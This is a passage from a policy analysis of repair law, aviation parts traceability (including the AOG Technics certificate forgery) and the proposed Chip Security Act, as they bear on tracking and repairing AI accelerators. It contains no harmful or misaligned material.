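Three US statutes restrict pairing: the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1596* (2024), the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1121* (2024) and the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 1483* (2025). All three define parts pairing as a manufacturer's practice of using software to identify components through a unique identifier. They don't forbid this identification. They forbid a manufacturer to use it to:

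- prevent or inhibit an owner or independent repairer from installing a working part or enabling its function, even if the manufacturer has not approved the part
- reduce the device's functionality or performance
- display misleading warnings about unidentified parts (in Oregon and Washington, only if the owner can't immediately dismiss them)

| | Oregon | Colorado | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
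| Pairing ban covers products first made and sold after | 1 January 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
| Type of product | Generally for personal, family or household use | Any hardware that depends on digital electronics, apart from listed exemptions | Generally for personal, family or household use |
| Delay before a new product is covered | One year | None | 180 days |
| Pairing expressly allowed for | Limiting a battery after a thermal event | Recording and displaying repairs; separate biometric parts | Separate biometric parts |
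| Enforcement | Attorney general, up to $1,000 a day | Civil penalties for a deceptive trade practice | Attorney general only, under the Consumer Protection Act |
| Reaches data-centre servers and accelerators | No | Yes, on the most natural reading | No |

Oregon's penalties apply only to violations from 1 July 2027, two and a half years after its pairing ban begins. The attorney general also can act only after a consumer complaint. In Colorado, a violation counts as a deceptive trade practice, according to a fiscal note (Colorado General Assembly, 2024).

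The iPhone 18 Pro's camera may become an early test of Colorado's law. If Repair Assistant rejects a working camera from another manufacturer, Apple would seem to inhibit an "otherwise functional" part, which the law forbids. Apple might reply that an uncalibrated camera isn't fully functional.

### Servers and accelerators under these laws

An H100 falls outside the Oregon and Washington laws because people don't generally use it at home. Both states also exclude products that have never been available for retail sale to a consumer. Both laws would normally cover a gaming GPU, even if a company bought it for a data centre, because the test is how people generally use the product.

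Colorado's law doesn't require a product to be for household use. It covers hardware first made, and first sold or used in the state, since 1 July 2021, and a company that supplies only businesses can count as a manufacturer. Manufacturers of covered products must offer owners and independent repairers the documentation, parts, firmware and tools for repair on fair terms. On this reading, those duties apply to the H100, but the ban on parts pairing doesn't, because the H100 was on sale before 2026. The ban would apply to an accelerator first made and sold after 1 January 2026.

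The closest exemption is for "industrial" equipment, and a manufacturer might argue that it includes servers. But the same clause lists construction, mining, forestry and road-building equipment, so lawmakers probably meant heavy machinery.

Other limits could matter more for hardware identities. Colorado requires makers of tractors and powered wheelchairs to help repairers reset security locks that a repair has triggered, but it expressly exempts digital electronic equipment. An accelerator maker could therefore have to sell a workshop a replacement module without having to give it the means to re-enroll the server. A manufacturer also doesn't have to supply parts, tools or documents if doing so would violate federal law, so export limits could still restrict repairs.

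Attestation probably counts as parts pairing under Colorado's definition, since the maker's software identifies a GPU by a unique identifier. Reporting that identifier is lawful, but slowing the GPU because an unapproved workshop fitted it would be unlawful for models that the ban covers. AMD's lock may fall outside the definition because the processor checks who signed the firmware, not the unique identifier of any part. The ban could therefore miss a lock that restricts used hardware more than Apple's does.

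### European rules

The European Union's repair directive (2024/1799) has applied since 31 July 2026. It bars makers from using hardware or software techniques to impede the repair of listed products unless they have legitimate and objective reasons. The list includes servers and data storage products, but the directive covers only goods that consumers buy, so it does not apply to a cloud company's accelerators.

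Separate EU product rules cover business servers, apart from some of the largest machines. Since March 2020, Regulation 2019/424 has required makers to fasten processors, graphics cards and other main parts so that repairers can remove them. This requirement covers fastenings such as screws and glue but does not ban software locks. Regulation 2023/1670, which covers phones and tablets, goes further on pairing by requiring makers, since June 2025, to give professional repairers the software they need to make paired parts work fully.

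### Colorado's critical-infrastructure bill

In 2026, Colorado lawmakers considered Senate Bill 26-090, a proposal to exempt information technology equipment intended for critical infrastructure from the state's right-to-repair law. The law is unusual in covering such equipment. The bill defined critical infrastructure as systems so vital that their loss would seriously harm national security, the economy, or public health or safety.

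TechSpot names Cisco and IBM among the bill's supporters. The Consumer Technology Association (2026), a trade group, also testified for it. The Colorado Politics opinion article *'Right to repair' makes sense for Colorado consumers* (2026) argued that a bad repair or unauthorised access to equipment that delivers electricity could quickly cause wider failures, which is much less likely with a phone.

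Opponents thought the exemption was too broad. iFixit's *A New Colorado Bill Could Blow a Hole* objected that the bill listed no products and relied on a loose federal definition. Consumer Reports (2026) made a similar objection in a letter to senators. A manufacturer could have argued that an ordinary server qualified for the exemption because hospitals and power companies buy the same model.

According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Exempt Critical Infrastructure from Right to Repair* (2026), lawmakers added a review by the attorney general, who would have considered whether buyers really intended to use the equipment in critical infrastructure, and whether the maker sold it under business or government contracts and not normally in shops. Most data-centre accelerators would easily have met the sales test, so the outcome would have depended on whether a data centre that trains AI models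 counts as critical infrastructure.

The Senate passed the bill by 22 votes to 13 on 16 April 2026. On 27 April, a House committee voted 7 to 4 against advancing it and then postponed it indefinitely, which ended it for that session. Colorado's law therefore still has no general exemption for servers.

### Theft, safety and the cost of repair

Manufacturers' best argument for pairing is that it deters theft. A stolen phone is worth less if its parts won't work properly in other phones, and Apple says that customers and law enforcement officials requested the lock on parts. The argument is plausible, but Apple's announcement gave no figures on thefts or the trade in stolen parts.

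The safety argument is strongest for batteries, which can catch fire. Oregon accepted a narrow version of it by letting manufacturers use pairing to limit a battery after a thermal event. Apple's *Parts Support for iPhone* also argues that parts can significantly affect a phone's safety, security and performance. That is a good reason to warn owners about counterfeits, but a weaker one for disabling a genuine part that an independent workshop has fitted correctly.

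Billy Rios, a security researcher who once hacked insulin pumps to show their maker that they were vulnerable, addressed the security argument in Colorado. He told the House committee that attackers work quickly and remotely and don't reverse engineer parts on individual machines, as The Colorado Sun (2026) reported. His point applies better to attacks on a running server than to tampering during delivery or repair, which AMD's lock and platform certificates are partly meant to prevent.

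Repairers argue that pairing lets manufacturers control who can repair a device and what the repair costs. *Oregon Passes Right to Repair Law*, by the law firm Reinhart, calls pairing a "soft barrier" because a replacement part may fit but work properly only if the manufacturer has supplied and approved it. In the Colorado debate, advocates gave the example of a server with a broken fan. A technician can fit a new fan in minutes, but the advocates said most manufacturers' firmware prevents the server from communicating with it.

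In its 2021 report to Congress, *Nixing the Fix*, the US Federal Trade Commission found little evidence to support manufacturers' justifications for repair restrictions. According to KUOW, it also found that a lack of tools, parts and software left many people with little choice but to replace broken electronics, and that this burden fell more heavily on low-income communities and communities of color. The report is five years old and predates Apple's Repair Assistant, so it is better evidence of why states acted than of how pairing works today.

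More recent figures come mainly from campaigners. The Repair Association, which lobbies for these laws, cites a Consumer Reports finding that 81 per cent of Americans have replaced a product because it failed. The association also estimates that people in Washington state discard 8,700 phones a day. Neither figure measures how much of this waste results from parts pairing, since people also replace phones because the battery is glued in or because they want a new one.

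Manufacturers disagree about the ban. Apple testified in defence of pairing in Oregon, while Google endorsed the bill as a model for other states. Google's position weakens the claim that phone makers need the banned practices to protect their customers.

The consumer evidence only partly applies to data centres. A cloud company can negotiate repair terms before it buys 10,000 GPUs, but someone with a broken phone cannot. A small firm with second-hand GPUs is in a weaker position than the cloud company, and the Shenzhen workshops' low prices suggest that a lock that forced the firm to replace GPUs rather than repair them would be expensive.

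### Recording an unrecognised part but letting it work

One compromise is to let an unrecognised part work while the device reports and records it. Colorado's law expressly allows manufacturers to use pairing to "record, catalog, and display" repairs. Apple already does something close to this with batteries, according to tests by REWA. With iOS 18.1, a third-party battery failed Repair Assistant and appeared as unverified, but the phone still displayed its health data, which was missing in earlier versions. REWA sells parts and repair solutions, so an independent test would be more convincing.

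Suppose a workshop replaces a failed accelerator module, G5, with G9. The two policies would have these effects:

| What G9 is | The server refuses parts without the maker's approval | The server records G9 and lets it work |
|---|---|---|
| A lawful module from an independent workshop | The module stays off until the maker approves it | The module works, and a later buyer can see the replacement |
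| A counterfeit | The module stays off | The module may work, but the owner gets a warning |
| A stolen module | The module stays off if the maker knows of the theft | The module works, but its key may identify it later |
| A diverted module with a valid certificate | The module works unless the maker checks its sales history | The module works, and the record shows when it arrived |

Recording is clearly better for honest owners because they can use the module at once and add evidence of its origin later. A buyer who cares about the module's history can refuse it or pay less. The warning would have to be more specific than Apple's "unknown" label and should distinguish a failed key check from a genuine key that no delta certificate mentions.

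Recording alone does little against theft, since the thief's customer still gets a working module. The maker could add a lock that the previous owner controls, as Apple does, and refuse G9 only if that owner had not released it. All three states exempt manufacturers from supplying tools that override anti-theft measures set by the owner. Their laws don't specify whether a locked part is still "otherwise functional" under the pairing ban, so a maker would be taking some legal risk.

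The compromise is weakest against diversion. An iPhone has to go online to finish a repair, but an accelerator can run for years on a closed network, and a smuggler has no reason to send the chip's repair log to anyone. Colorado's exception covers recording and displaying repairs on the device, with no mention of sending the log to the maker or a regulator, although the pairing ban doesn't seem to forbid this.

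An advantage of requiring the maker's approval is that workshops in China could not get it from NVIDIA for restricted GPUs, so they could not fit replacement modules without breaking the lock. A lock on whole modules would not stop them from repairing fans, circuit boards and memory, though. Extending the lock to memory chips and small board components would block more of these repairs, but it would also make independent repair much harder for lawful owners everywhere else.

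## Aircraft parts: records traced back to manufacture

Airlines keep undocumented disks out of jet engines by checking paperwork. No software lock stops a mechanic from fitting one. A gap in the paperwork can make a sound disk almost worthless. Aviation records track a part through many operators and workshops, so they are a useful model for an accelerator's custody record.

### Why accumulated use matters

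An engine disk is the metal wheel that holds a ring of blades. Each flight spins it up to full speed and back down, and the repeated stress gradually weakens the metal. Airlines measure this wear in cycles, normally one per flight. The designer sets a maximum number of cycles, the aviation authority approves it, and the airline must remove the disk before exceeding it. Aviation Maintenance Magazine describes the limit as a known safe point before which fatigue is unlikely to cause a failure.

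Under US law, a life-limited part is any part with a mandatory replacement limit, according to eCFR's *Disposition of life-limited aircraft parts*. Some limits are in hours or calendar days. Most life-limited parts are in engines. Their failure could be dangerous, and designers can't reasonably provide a backup for them.

A disk with 500 cycles left can look the same as one with 15,000, so an airline has to rely on records for the count. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed stricter rules on removed parts, it reported that accident investigations and routine surveillance had found aircraft with parts that had exceeded their limits (FAA, 2000).

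### What the law requires and what buyers ask for

A file that accounts for a part's whole life since manufacture gives it "back-to-birth" traceability. The airlines' trade association, IATA, compares the law with commercial practice in IATA's *Guidance Material and Best Practices for Life-Limited Parts (LLPs) Traceability* (2020):

| | US rules | EU rules | Buyers and lessors |
|---|---|---|---|
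| Use so far | Total time on the part | Limit, use so far and life remaining | The same, with documents to prove it |
| Earlier installations | Needed only if the total is otherwise uncertain | A service history, with every earlier installation for some engine parts | Every installation since manufacture |
| Accidents | No clearance statement | No clearance statement | A clearance statement for the engine or aircraft |

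In 1992 the FAA's chief counsel advised that an operator needs to trace a part back to manufacture only if its records are too incomplete to establish the part's total use. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives a similar answer in *Is there any European requirement to maintain the back-to-birth traceability*, noting that European regulations don't use the term. Operators must keep a log card for each life-limited part. They can discard a repair's detailed records once an equivalent job supersedes it, but must keep them for at least 36 months.

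EU law comes closest to requiring back-to-birth records for engine parts whose life limit depends on the engine they were in. An engine running at higher thrust may use up a disk's life faster, so the operator needs records of every earlier installation to calculate the disk's remaining life.

Buyers originally wanted extra documents because of calculation errors and parts of dubious origin. IATA acknowledges this but argues that many newer demands have no obvious justification. Once one buyer insists on a document, others become reluctant to accept a part without it, in case they can't resell it. The seller often can't produce the document because nobody had to create it at the time.

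The Aviation Suppliers Association, which represents parts distributors, complains in *Back-to-Birth Traceability is STILL NOT a Legal Requirement* (2019) that some people now want back-to-birth records even for expendable parts, which traditionally didn't have them. Airlines and distributors trade in used parts and would benefit from less paperwork, while IATA points out that engine makers profit when buyers choose new parts. Still, airlines and distributors are right that the law doesn't require these records, and US and European regulators agree.

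In practice, the commercial standard often decides whether anyone will reuse a part. *Enabling Circularity in the Aerospace Maintenance Ecosystem through Generative-AI Driven Back-to-Birth Traceability* (2026) describes complete records as a strict condition for reuse, without distinguishing the commercial standard from the law. It attributes many gaps in the records to data scattered across several airlines.

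### One disk from manufacture to retirement

IATA recommends one electronic file per part, which passes from each operator to the next. If the file is in the cloud, each holder can have permission to add information but not to change earlier entries. Suppose a disk has a limit of 20,000 cycles at a lower thrust rating and 15,000 at a higher one. (These limits are invented, as are the prices below.) Airline A flies it first and later sells it to airline B:

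| Event | Main entry | Who signs | Total cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Part number, serial number and confirmation that the disk is new | Manufacturer | 0 |
| Installation in engine E1 | Date, engine, aircraft and thrust rating | Approved workshop certifies the work | 0 |
| Removal from E1 | Cycles at each thrust rating and cycles remaining | Airline A before the workshop visit; the workshop after it | 6,000 |
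| Repair | Work done and any new part number or limit | Approved workshop | 6,000 |
| Sale to airline B | Final status, history of installations and accident clearance | Airline A | 6,000 |
| Installation in engine E2 | New engine, aircraft and higher thrust rating | Approved workshop certifies the work | 6,000 |
| Workshop visit | Updated status before and after | Airline B, then the workshop | 9,000 |
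| Retirement | Final count and what happened to the disk | Airline B | 16,500 |

The manufacturer doesn't always issue a separate certificate for each disk. Subcontractors deliver many parts in batches, and a disk may reach its first airline inside a new engine. IATA then accepts the engine's delivery documents if they identify the disk by part and serial number and confirm that it is new.

When an engine goes to a workshop, Airline A lists its life-limited parts on the way in and the workshop lists them on the way out. If the workshop replaces the disk, the old disk's serial number appears only on the first list. To hide the exchange, someone would need to falsify both lists or rely on nobody comparing them.

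After a repair, the workshop issues an authorised release certificate, which describes the work and releases the part for service. The certificate is FAA Form 8130-3 in the US and EASA Form 1 in the EU. Manufacturers also use these forms for new spare parts. The certificate covers the disk's condition and the work done on it at a particular time. The disk's accumulated use is recorded in the status sheets and installation history. A workshop may add the cycle count to Form 1, but even a valid certificate does not contain the disk's complete history.

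A contractor can sign for an airline if the airline confirms the arrangement in a letter. If an airline has gone out of business and its lessor has repossessed the engine, an engineering firm hired by the lessor can certify the records. Somebody also has to log the cycles from flights between leases, even though the aircraft isn't flying for an airline.

Corrections must leave the original entry visible. Preferably, whoever made the mistake reissues the document. When that isn't possible, the current holder explains the error in a letter, attaches evidence and marks the correction on the old document. In an electronic file, the correction should be added with a signature and date.

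### Remaining cycles and the price of a gap

For a disk with a single limit, the calculation is:

remaining cycles = life limit − cycles used

When airline A sells the disk, it has 20,000 − 6,000 = 14,000 cycles left at the lower thrust rating. Airline B then flies 3,000 cycles at the higher rating. A simple way to combine the two is to count each airline's use as a share of the limit that applied to it:

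share used = 6,000 ÷ 20,000 + 3,000 ÷ 15,000 = 30% + 20% = 50%

The disk has half its life left, which is 10,000 cycles at the lower rating or 7,500 at the higher one. If B keeps the disk at the higher rating, B must retire it after 7,500 more cycles, for a total of 16,500. Some engine makers use more complicated formulas that account for the severity of operations and the environment, so a single flight may use up more or less than one cycle.

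The price of a used disk depends largely on its remaining life. Suppose B offers the disk after 9,000 cycles to a buyer who would pay $20 for each remaining cycle at the lower rating. With complete records, the disk is worth $200,000. Gaps in A's records would reduce that in different ways:

| What is missing | What the buyer can work out | Value to this buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 cycles left | $200,000 |
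| The thrust ratings, but not the total | If all 9,000 cycles were at the higher rating, 60% is used and 8,000 cycles are left | At most $160,000, if the buyer accepts the worst case |
| Old supporting documents, though other evidence establishes the use | 10,000 cycles left | Up to $200,000, but some buyers will refuse |
| The number of cycles flown during one year | No reliable total | Scrap value unless someone can rebuild the count |

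The worst-case calculation may not be enough for an EU operator, which needs the installation history when the limit varies by engine. In the last case, the missing year might have added 200 cycles or 2,000, and EASA's guidance excludes a part without satisfactory evidence of its current life. B could search aircraft logs for other evidence of the missing flights. If B finds none, even a thorough inspection of the disk can't replace the missing count.

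### Marking, segregating and destroying retired parts

US law puts the duty to control a removed part on the person who removes it, even if that person runs an unlicensed dismantling business. The FAA's rule, which has applied to removals since April 2002, requires a method that deters anyone from installing the part after it reaches its limit. There are six named methods, and the FAA can approve others:

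- The remover can keep a record of the part number, serial number and current life status.
- They can attach a tag or other record with the same information.
- They can mark the life status on the part temporarily.
- They can mark it permanently.
- They can store the part separately from usable ones and keep a record of it.
- They can mutilate it so that nobody can repair it or make it appear airworthy.

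A mechanic who removes a disk for maintenance and puts it back in the same engine is exempt if the disk's life status hasn't changed and the engine hasn't run without it. In other cases, anyone who removes a disk and later sells or transfers it must pass on the mark, tag or record, unless they mutilate the disk first.

The rule lets an airline keep an expired disk on a separate shelf with an accurate record, perhaps for training or in case the maker extends its life. This is cheaper than destroying the disk, but a thief or careless employee could still put it back into circulation. EU rules require workshops to segregate expired parts and permanently remove unsalvageable ones from the supply system.

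Congress also barred the US rule from requiring owners to mark parts they had removed before it took effect, according to FAA's *Safe Disposition of Life-Limited Aircraft Parts* (2002). Old parts could therefore remain in storage without the new markings, and their next users would have to rely on whatever records survived.

Distributors of these parts can seek accreditation, in which an outside body checks their competence and record-keeping against an industry standard. Accreditation is voluntary, although buyers can insist on it. It helps a buyer choose a supplier but doesn't prove that a particular certificate is genuine.

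### How AOG Technics forged release certificates

AOG Technics, a small London distributor, showed how easily false paperwork could get through this system. Its director, Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala, ran it from his home in Surrey. From January 2019 to July 2023, the company sold more than 60,000 engine parts worth £6.9 million with forged release certificates, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud*.

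Zamora altered genuine certificates on his home computer. He also created false shipping memos to make it appear that AOG had bought parts directly from manufacturers such as Safran, a French engine maker. Customers received documents signed by invented sales and quality managers. Henrys reports in *Former DJ jailed after selling £7 million of counterfeit aircraft parts* that one of these managers was called "Johnny Rico" and that only Zamora and three members of his household were ever on the payroll.

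Most of the parts were for the CFM56, CFM International's engine for older Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s. Ethiopian Airlines bought 5,627 parts, including seals, bushings, vanes, bolts and washers, for about £1.1 million. A back-to-birth file would have been little help in checking most of these, because parts like bolts and washers aren't normally tracked individually. Buyers relied on the release certificate, which Zamora forged.

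The scheme ended after an airline asked Safran whether the documents for one part were authentic. Safran found that the certificate was fake and alerted the authorities. UK and EU regulators issued safety notices on 4 August 2023, and the FAA followed on 21 September, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *AOG Technics Ltd* (2024).

CFM searched its records and the documents that AOG handed over under a court order. By early October it had linked 126 engines to suspect parts. Sixteen were in CFM's own workshops, because CFM had bought some of the parts through other suppliers, Zee Business' *Jet engine maker CFM says suspect parts reached its own repair shops* reported. Later that month the count rose to 145, and airlines had removed more than half of those engines from service, according to Insurance Journal's *GE, Safran Find Bogus Parts on More Jet Engines in AOG Probe* (2023).

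Those 145 engines were less than 1 per cent of the 22,600 CFM56s in use, and CFM had heard of no safety incidents. The fraud still cost airlines and manufacturers an estimated £39.3 million, more than five times what AOG's customers paid for the parts. American Airlines never bought from AOG directly, but it found suspect parts in 28 engines and lost more than £21 million.

Zamora pleaded guilty to fraudulent trading in December 2025. A London court sentenced him to four years and eight months in prison on 23 February 2026. Proceedings to recover the profits of the crime were still open then.

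### Reforms after the fraud

Airlines and manufacturers, including American Airlines, Boeing, Airbus, GE Aerospace and Safran, formed the Aviation Supply Chain Integrity Coalition, which published 13 recommendations in October 2024. The recommendations covered supplier accreditation, digital documents and signatures, and better tracing of parts, according to GE Aerospace's *Coalition Delivers Report to Help Prevent Future Unapproved Parts* (2024).

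A year later, 90 per cent of companies that answered the coalition's survey said they used suppliers that met voluntary accreditation standards. Seventy per cent had taken action towards digital release certificates or other digital checks, and the rest intended to, according to GE Aerospace's *Aviation Coalition Report Shows Progress Implementing Recommendations to Prevent Unapproved Parts* (2025). These figures probably overstate the industry's progress, because companies reported on themselves, the respondents included coalition members, and "taken action" can mean anything from planning a new system to using one every day.

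GE Aerospace is addressing the forgery more directly by introducing a tool in its workshops that checks the signer's identity, employment and authority. In 2020, IATA advised that buyers of life-limited parts shouldn't need to verify who signed a record, because regulators approve and audit the quality systems of airlines and workshops. That advice is reasonable if the document came from an approved company, but a forger can copy the company's name as well as the signature.

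Other work aims to make records easier to exchange. SAE International's *Component Traceability Requirements for Life-Limited Parts* (2024) gives landing-gear suppliers a common definition of back-to-birth traceability. IATA (2026) promotes supplier accreditation and the use of blockchain to trace parts. A blockchain is a shared ledger whose past entries are hard to alter, but it would still have stored Zamora's false certificates unless somebody had checked them first.

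### What transfers to accelerators

An accelerator record could use the two lists from a workshop visit. Before a repair, the owner would list the key of every module in a server, and the workshop would list them again afterwards. If module G5 was missing from the second list, both companies would have to account for it. The lists would make it harder for a dishonest repair handler to keep a customer's GPU and would provide evidence for a delta certificate.

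Release certificates would work better with accelerators than with aircraft parts. An engine disk has a serial number but no private key, so a buyer can't use cryptography to verify which disk it is. With an accelerator, a workshop could sign a digital certificate naming the device's public key, and the buyer could then send the device a fresh challenge to check that it holds the matching private key. Editing a genuine certificate, as Zamora did, would invalidate the signature. A smuggler could still get a false certificate by bribing a workshop or obtaining its signing key.

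Records like those kept for aircraft parts would need new entries to be used for export control. IATA calls the chain of legal owners "commercial trace" and distinguishes it from the operational history that shows whether a part is fit for use. An export regulator cares much more about who holds an accelerator and where it is than about how many hours it has run. A record modelled too closely on an engine disk's could omit a sale to a shell company even if it described every repair correctly.

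The start date would also be a problem. IATA doesn't require documents in its format for events in a part's history before the end of 2020. A similar exemption would be fair to someone who bought an H100 lawfully and kept few records, but a smuggler could use it to explain years missing from a diverted H100's records. The maker's sales records would be the obvious way to check, except in a case like Hsu's.

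The practice of physically destroying scrapped parts could be applied to GPUs fairly easily. A recycler would have to crush the die itself, not just the circuit board. A regulator worried about false claims of scrapping could require a witness or, if the GPU still works, an attestation from it just before it is destroyed.

Aviation's penalty for missing records is much harder to reproduce. An airline that installs a disk with an unknown history risks a fatal accident, and its regulator can ground the aircraft. Aviation rules also restrict who can repair parts and approve them for service, and regulators inspect those companies. Accelerators have no comparable licensing system. A government could create one, but its inspectors would have no authority over the workshops in Shenzhen.

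An accelerator still works without documentation, and a buyer can learn most of what matters about its performance by running it under a heavy load for a week. If it fails a month later, usually a job is interrupted and the GPU has to be replaced. The buyer might reasonably prefer a cheap, undocumented H100 to a documented one at full price. Documentation would affect the price only if customers, lenders, insurers or the law required it.

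The AOG case came to light because an airline asked the manufacturer about a suspicious part. The airline had good reason to ask, since a bad part could endanger its passengers. But someone who suspects that a used H100 was diverted has a reason not to ask NVIDIA, because they could lose the GPU and be investigated. An automatic check when an accelerator joins a cloud provider's fleet would not rely on the buyer to ask, but it would miss accelerators that never join such a fleet.

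## The Chip Security Act, export rules and proposed chip registries

In December 2026 the US Congress was close to giving the Commerce Department new powers to track AI chips abroad. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way to reveal diversion, and would let the department record where each chip is and who uses it. Senator Cotton introduced the Senate version on 8 May 2025, and the House version followed a week later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

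As of 4 December the Act was not law. Eastland, citing people familiar with the negotiations, reported that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill and that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, had just given it. Those people described the changes to the text as minimal. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

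### From the 2025 bill to the 2026 amendment

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) is a short bill about chip location. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Huizenga offered in June, is longer and leaves more decisions to the Commerce Department. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), lawmakers circulated further revisions that month, so the final wording could differ from both.

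| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the main requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| What the security mechanism must verify | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Licence holders must report credible information | Commerce may require reports when a mechanism can't rule out diversion |
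| Government record | Optional; location and current end user | The same |
| Who must supply information for it | Holders of a licence or other authorisation | Anyone involved in design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution, export or licensed transfer |
| Waiver | None | Commerce may waive the requirements if they put US chips at an undue disadvantage |

An August 2025 amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) already included the longer deadline of one year, but it still required location verification. The June 2026 version covers only destinations of concern, which are countries under a US arms embargo (including China) and any others that Commerce adds. An accelerator moved from Singapore to Malaysia without permission would be in the wrong place under the 2025 bill but might not be flagged under the 2026 version. Prosecutors allege that the servers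 in the Lui case went to Malaysia before China.

The 2025 bill would have required licence holders to report promptly if they learned that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been tampered with. The June amendment also lets Commerce leave this duty out of its rules. If Commerce does include a reporting duty, it could cover more cases, because a chip that simply stops responding would count.

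Many repairs would set off that trigger. A GPU on a workshop bench can't confirm its location, and at the repair rates reported by the trade, a fleet of 1,000 would lose contact with one every day or two. The June amendment directs Commerce to allow reasonable time to check or repair the security mechanism, which would help with false alarms. Neither version requires operators to announce repairs beforehand, so Commerce would have to add that requirement to its rules to distinguish a GPU under repair from a missing one.

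### Resale abroad and at home

Both versions cover exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which US export law defines as changes in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. The security requirement would therefore apply if a Malaysian cloud company sold a used server to another Malaysian company. On the most natural reading, it would apply even if the server left the United States before the Act. A company that moves the server between two of its own Malaysian sites and keeps using it for the same purpose does not make a transfer.

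The June amendment does not direct Commerce to apply any requirement to chips inside the United States. Hsu bought his GPUs from Lenovo in what looked like a domestic sale, so the government's record would not necessarily have included them. Chips enter the system when an exporter declares them, which smugglers avoid by calling GPUs "adapters."

### Who has to supply information

A later buyer, repairer or refurbisher has no duty as such under either version. The 2025 bill would have reached one only if it held an export licence or other authorisation. The June amendment covers more people, but through what they do with the chip:

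| Person | Duty to supply information under the June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|
| Second-hand buyer who keeps the chip | None named |
| Owner who resells the chip abroad | Yes, as a seller, if Commerce requires it |
| Refurbisher who resells the chip abroad | Yes, as a seller, if Commerce requires it |
| Workshop that repairs the chip and returns it | None named |
| Recycler who destroys the chip | None named |

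The term "oversight" is vague enough that Commerce might apply it to a buyer who operates a data centre. A workshop that only repairs boards would be harder to fit into the list. Commerce would also have trouble punishing a small dealer abroad, although it could cut the dealer off from US exports.

The record would contain less than a custody record. It must include a chip's location and current end user, but Commerce could comply with the Act while overwriting the previous user's entry after each sale. Commerce may verify ownership but doesn't have to record the owner, so a leasing company could be missing from the record. Neither version of the Act requires a serial number, key or certificate. Both define a covered product as a chip, computer or other product, so Commerce could list a server as a single item, and the record then wouldn't show that a GPU had been removed from the server.

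The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate for the committee's version of the bill, assumes that companies without export licences would have the information readily available when Commerce asked for it. This is probably true of a chip maker, but less likely to be true of a dealer who bought used servers from a broker with poor files.

Under the same estimate, Commerce would have the equivalent of ten extra employees, at a total cost of $12 million up to 2031. They would write the rules, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports to Congress. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Ten people couldn't track the resale and repair of that many chips by hand, so makers and operators would have to send entries automatically.

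Those entries might also be wrong from the start. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), which summarises other outlets' reporting, cites a Bloomberg report that NVIDIA's disclosures to the US government understated its Megaspeed sales by about 50,000 chips. If so, a government record based on those disclosures would have omitted more chips than most known smuggling cases involve.

### Repair and disposal in the Act

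The June amendment lists several acceptable security mechanisms, including periodic audits at the approved site, signals that verify a chip's location, and signed statements by a company that it can account for all its chips. The amendment calls these statements "attestations", though elsewhere in this field attestations come from a device. Commerce can choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies.

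Repair and disposal appear only in the rules for company statements. These would require a US-headquartered company or its subsidiary to certify that it keeps continuous and sufficiently secure control of the chips and of their operation, repair and disposal. A July 2025 draft from the U.S. House of Representatives covered only control and operation, and repair and disposal had been added by the following summer.

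The new wording covers repairs only if the company carries them out or directly supervises them. An American cloud company with its own technicians in Malaysia could easily meet this condition. A warranty return is harder to fit, because the cloud company may get a different unit back and it is unclear whether it would still have continuous control of a GPU it had sent away. It would be sensible to record the old and new keys and treat the exchange as a transfer, but the amendment doesn't require this.

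The disposal rule could make it harder to falsely report a chip as scrapped, since a company would be certifying something it could later have to prove. But it does not require anyone to destroy the die, witness the destruction or revoke the chip's certificate.

Audits are weaker evidence than they seem. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an operator with advance notice could move incriminating equipment before inspectors arrive. Rehman claims no legal experience, but the alleged use of dummy servers in the Supermicro case supports the point.

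### Export rules that already apply to repairs

The Act would add to the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department's rules for products with both civilian and military uses. These rules already restrict who can send a replacement part or service a diverted device.

License Exception RPL lets exporters send certain replacements abroad without a new licence. Suppose a company has an H100 server in a country where H100s need a licence, and module G5 fails. A supplier can use the exception to send a replacement, G9, under these main conditions:

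- The original export was lawful, and nobody has broken its terms.
- G9 replaces G5 one for one and doesn't improve the equipment.
- The supplier either made the original export or has confirmed that it was authorised.
- Somebody destroys G5 abroad or promptly returns it to the supplier.

The exception also covers returning a repaired device to the country it came from, again only if the repair does not upgrade it. An exporter could not use the exception to replace an H100 with an H200.

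These conditions resemble a small custody system, because each replacement must correspond to a part taken out of use. The supplier must keep records, normally for five years, and Commerce can inspect them. But the supplier doesn't have to file an entry with Commerce for each exchange or check either module's key. A supplier that relied on labels would therefore be vulnerable to warranty substitution.

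Commerce left this exception available when it first controlled advanced AI chips in October 2022. It has revised those controls several times since, so a supplier has to check which restrictions now apply to each destination. A smuggled H100 in Shenzhen fails the first condition regardless. An A100 that reached China before the ban might meet it, though other limits on China may also apply.

General Prohibition Ten forbids anyone to buy, sell, move, store, use or service an item if they know that an export violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. Knowledge includes awareness that a violation is highly probable, and a person who deliberately avoids the facts can count as knowing them. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could violate the prohibition, because Huawei had probably developed or produced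 them in breach of US rules.

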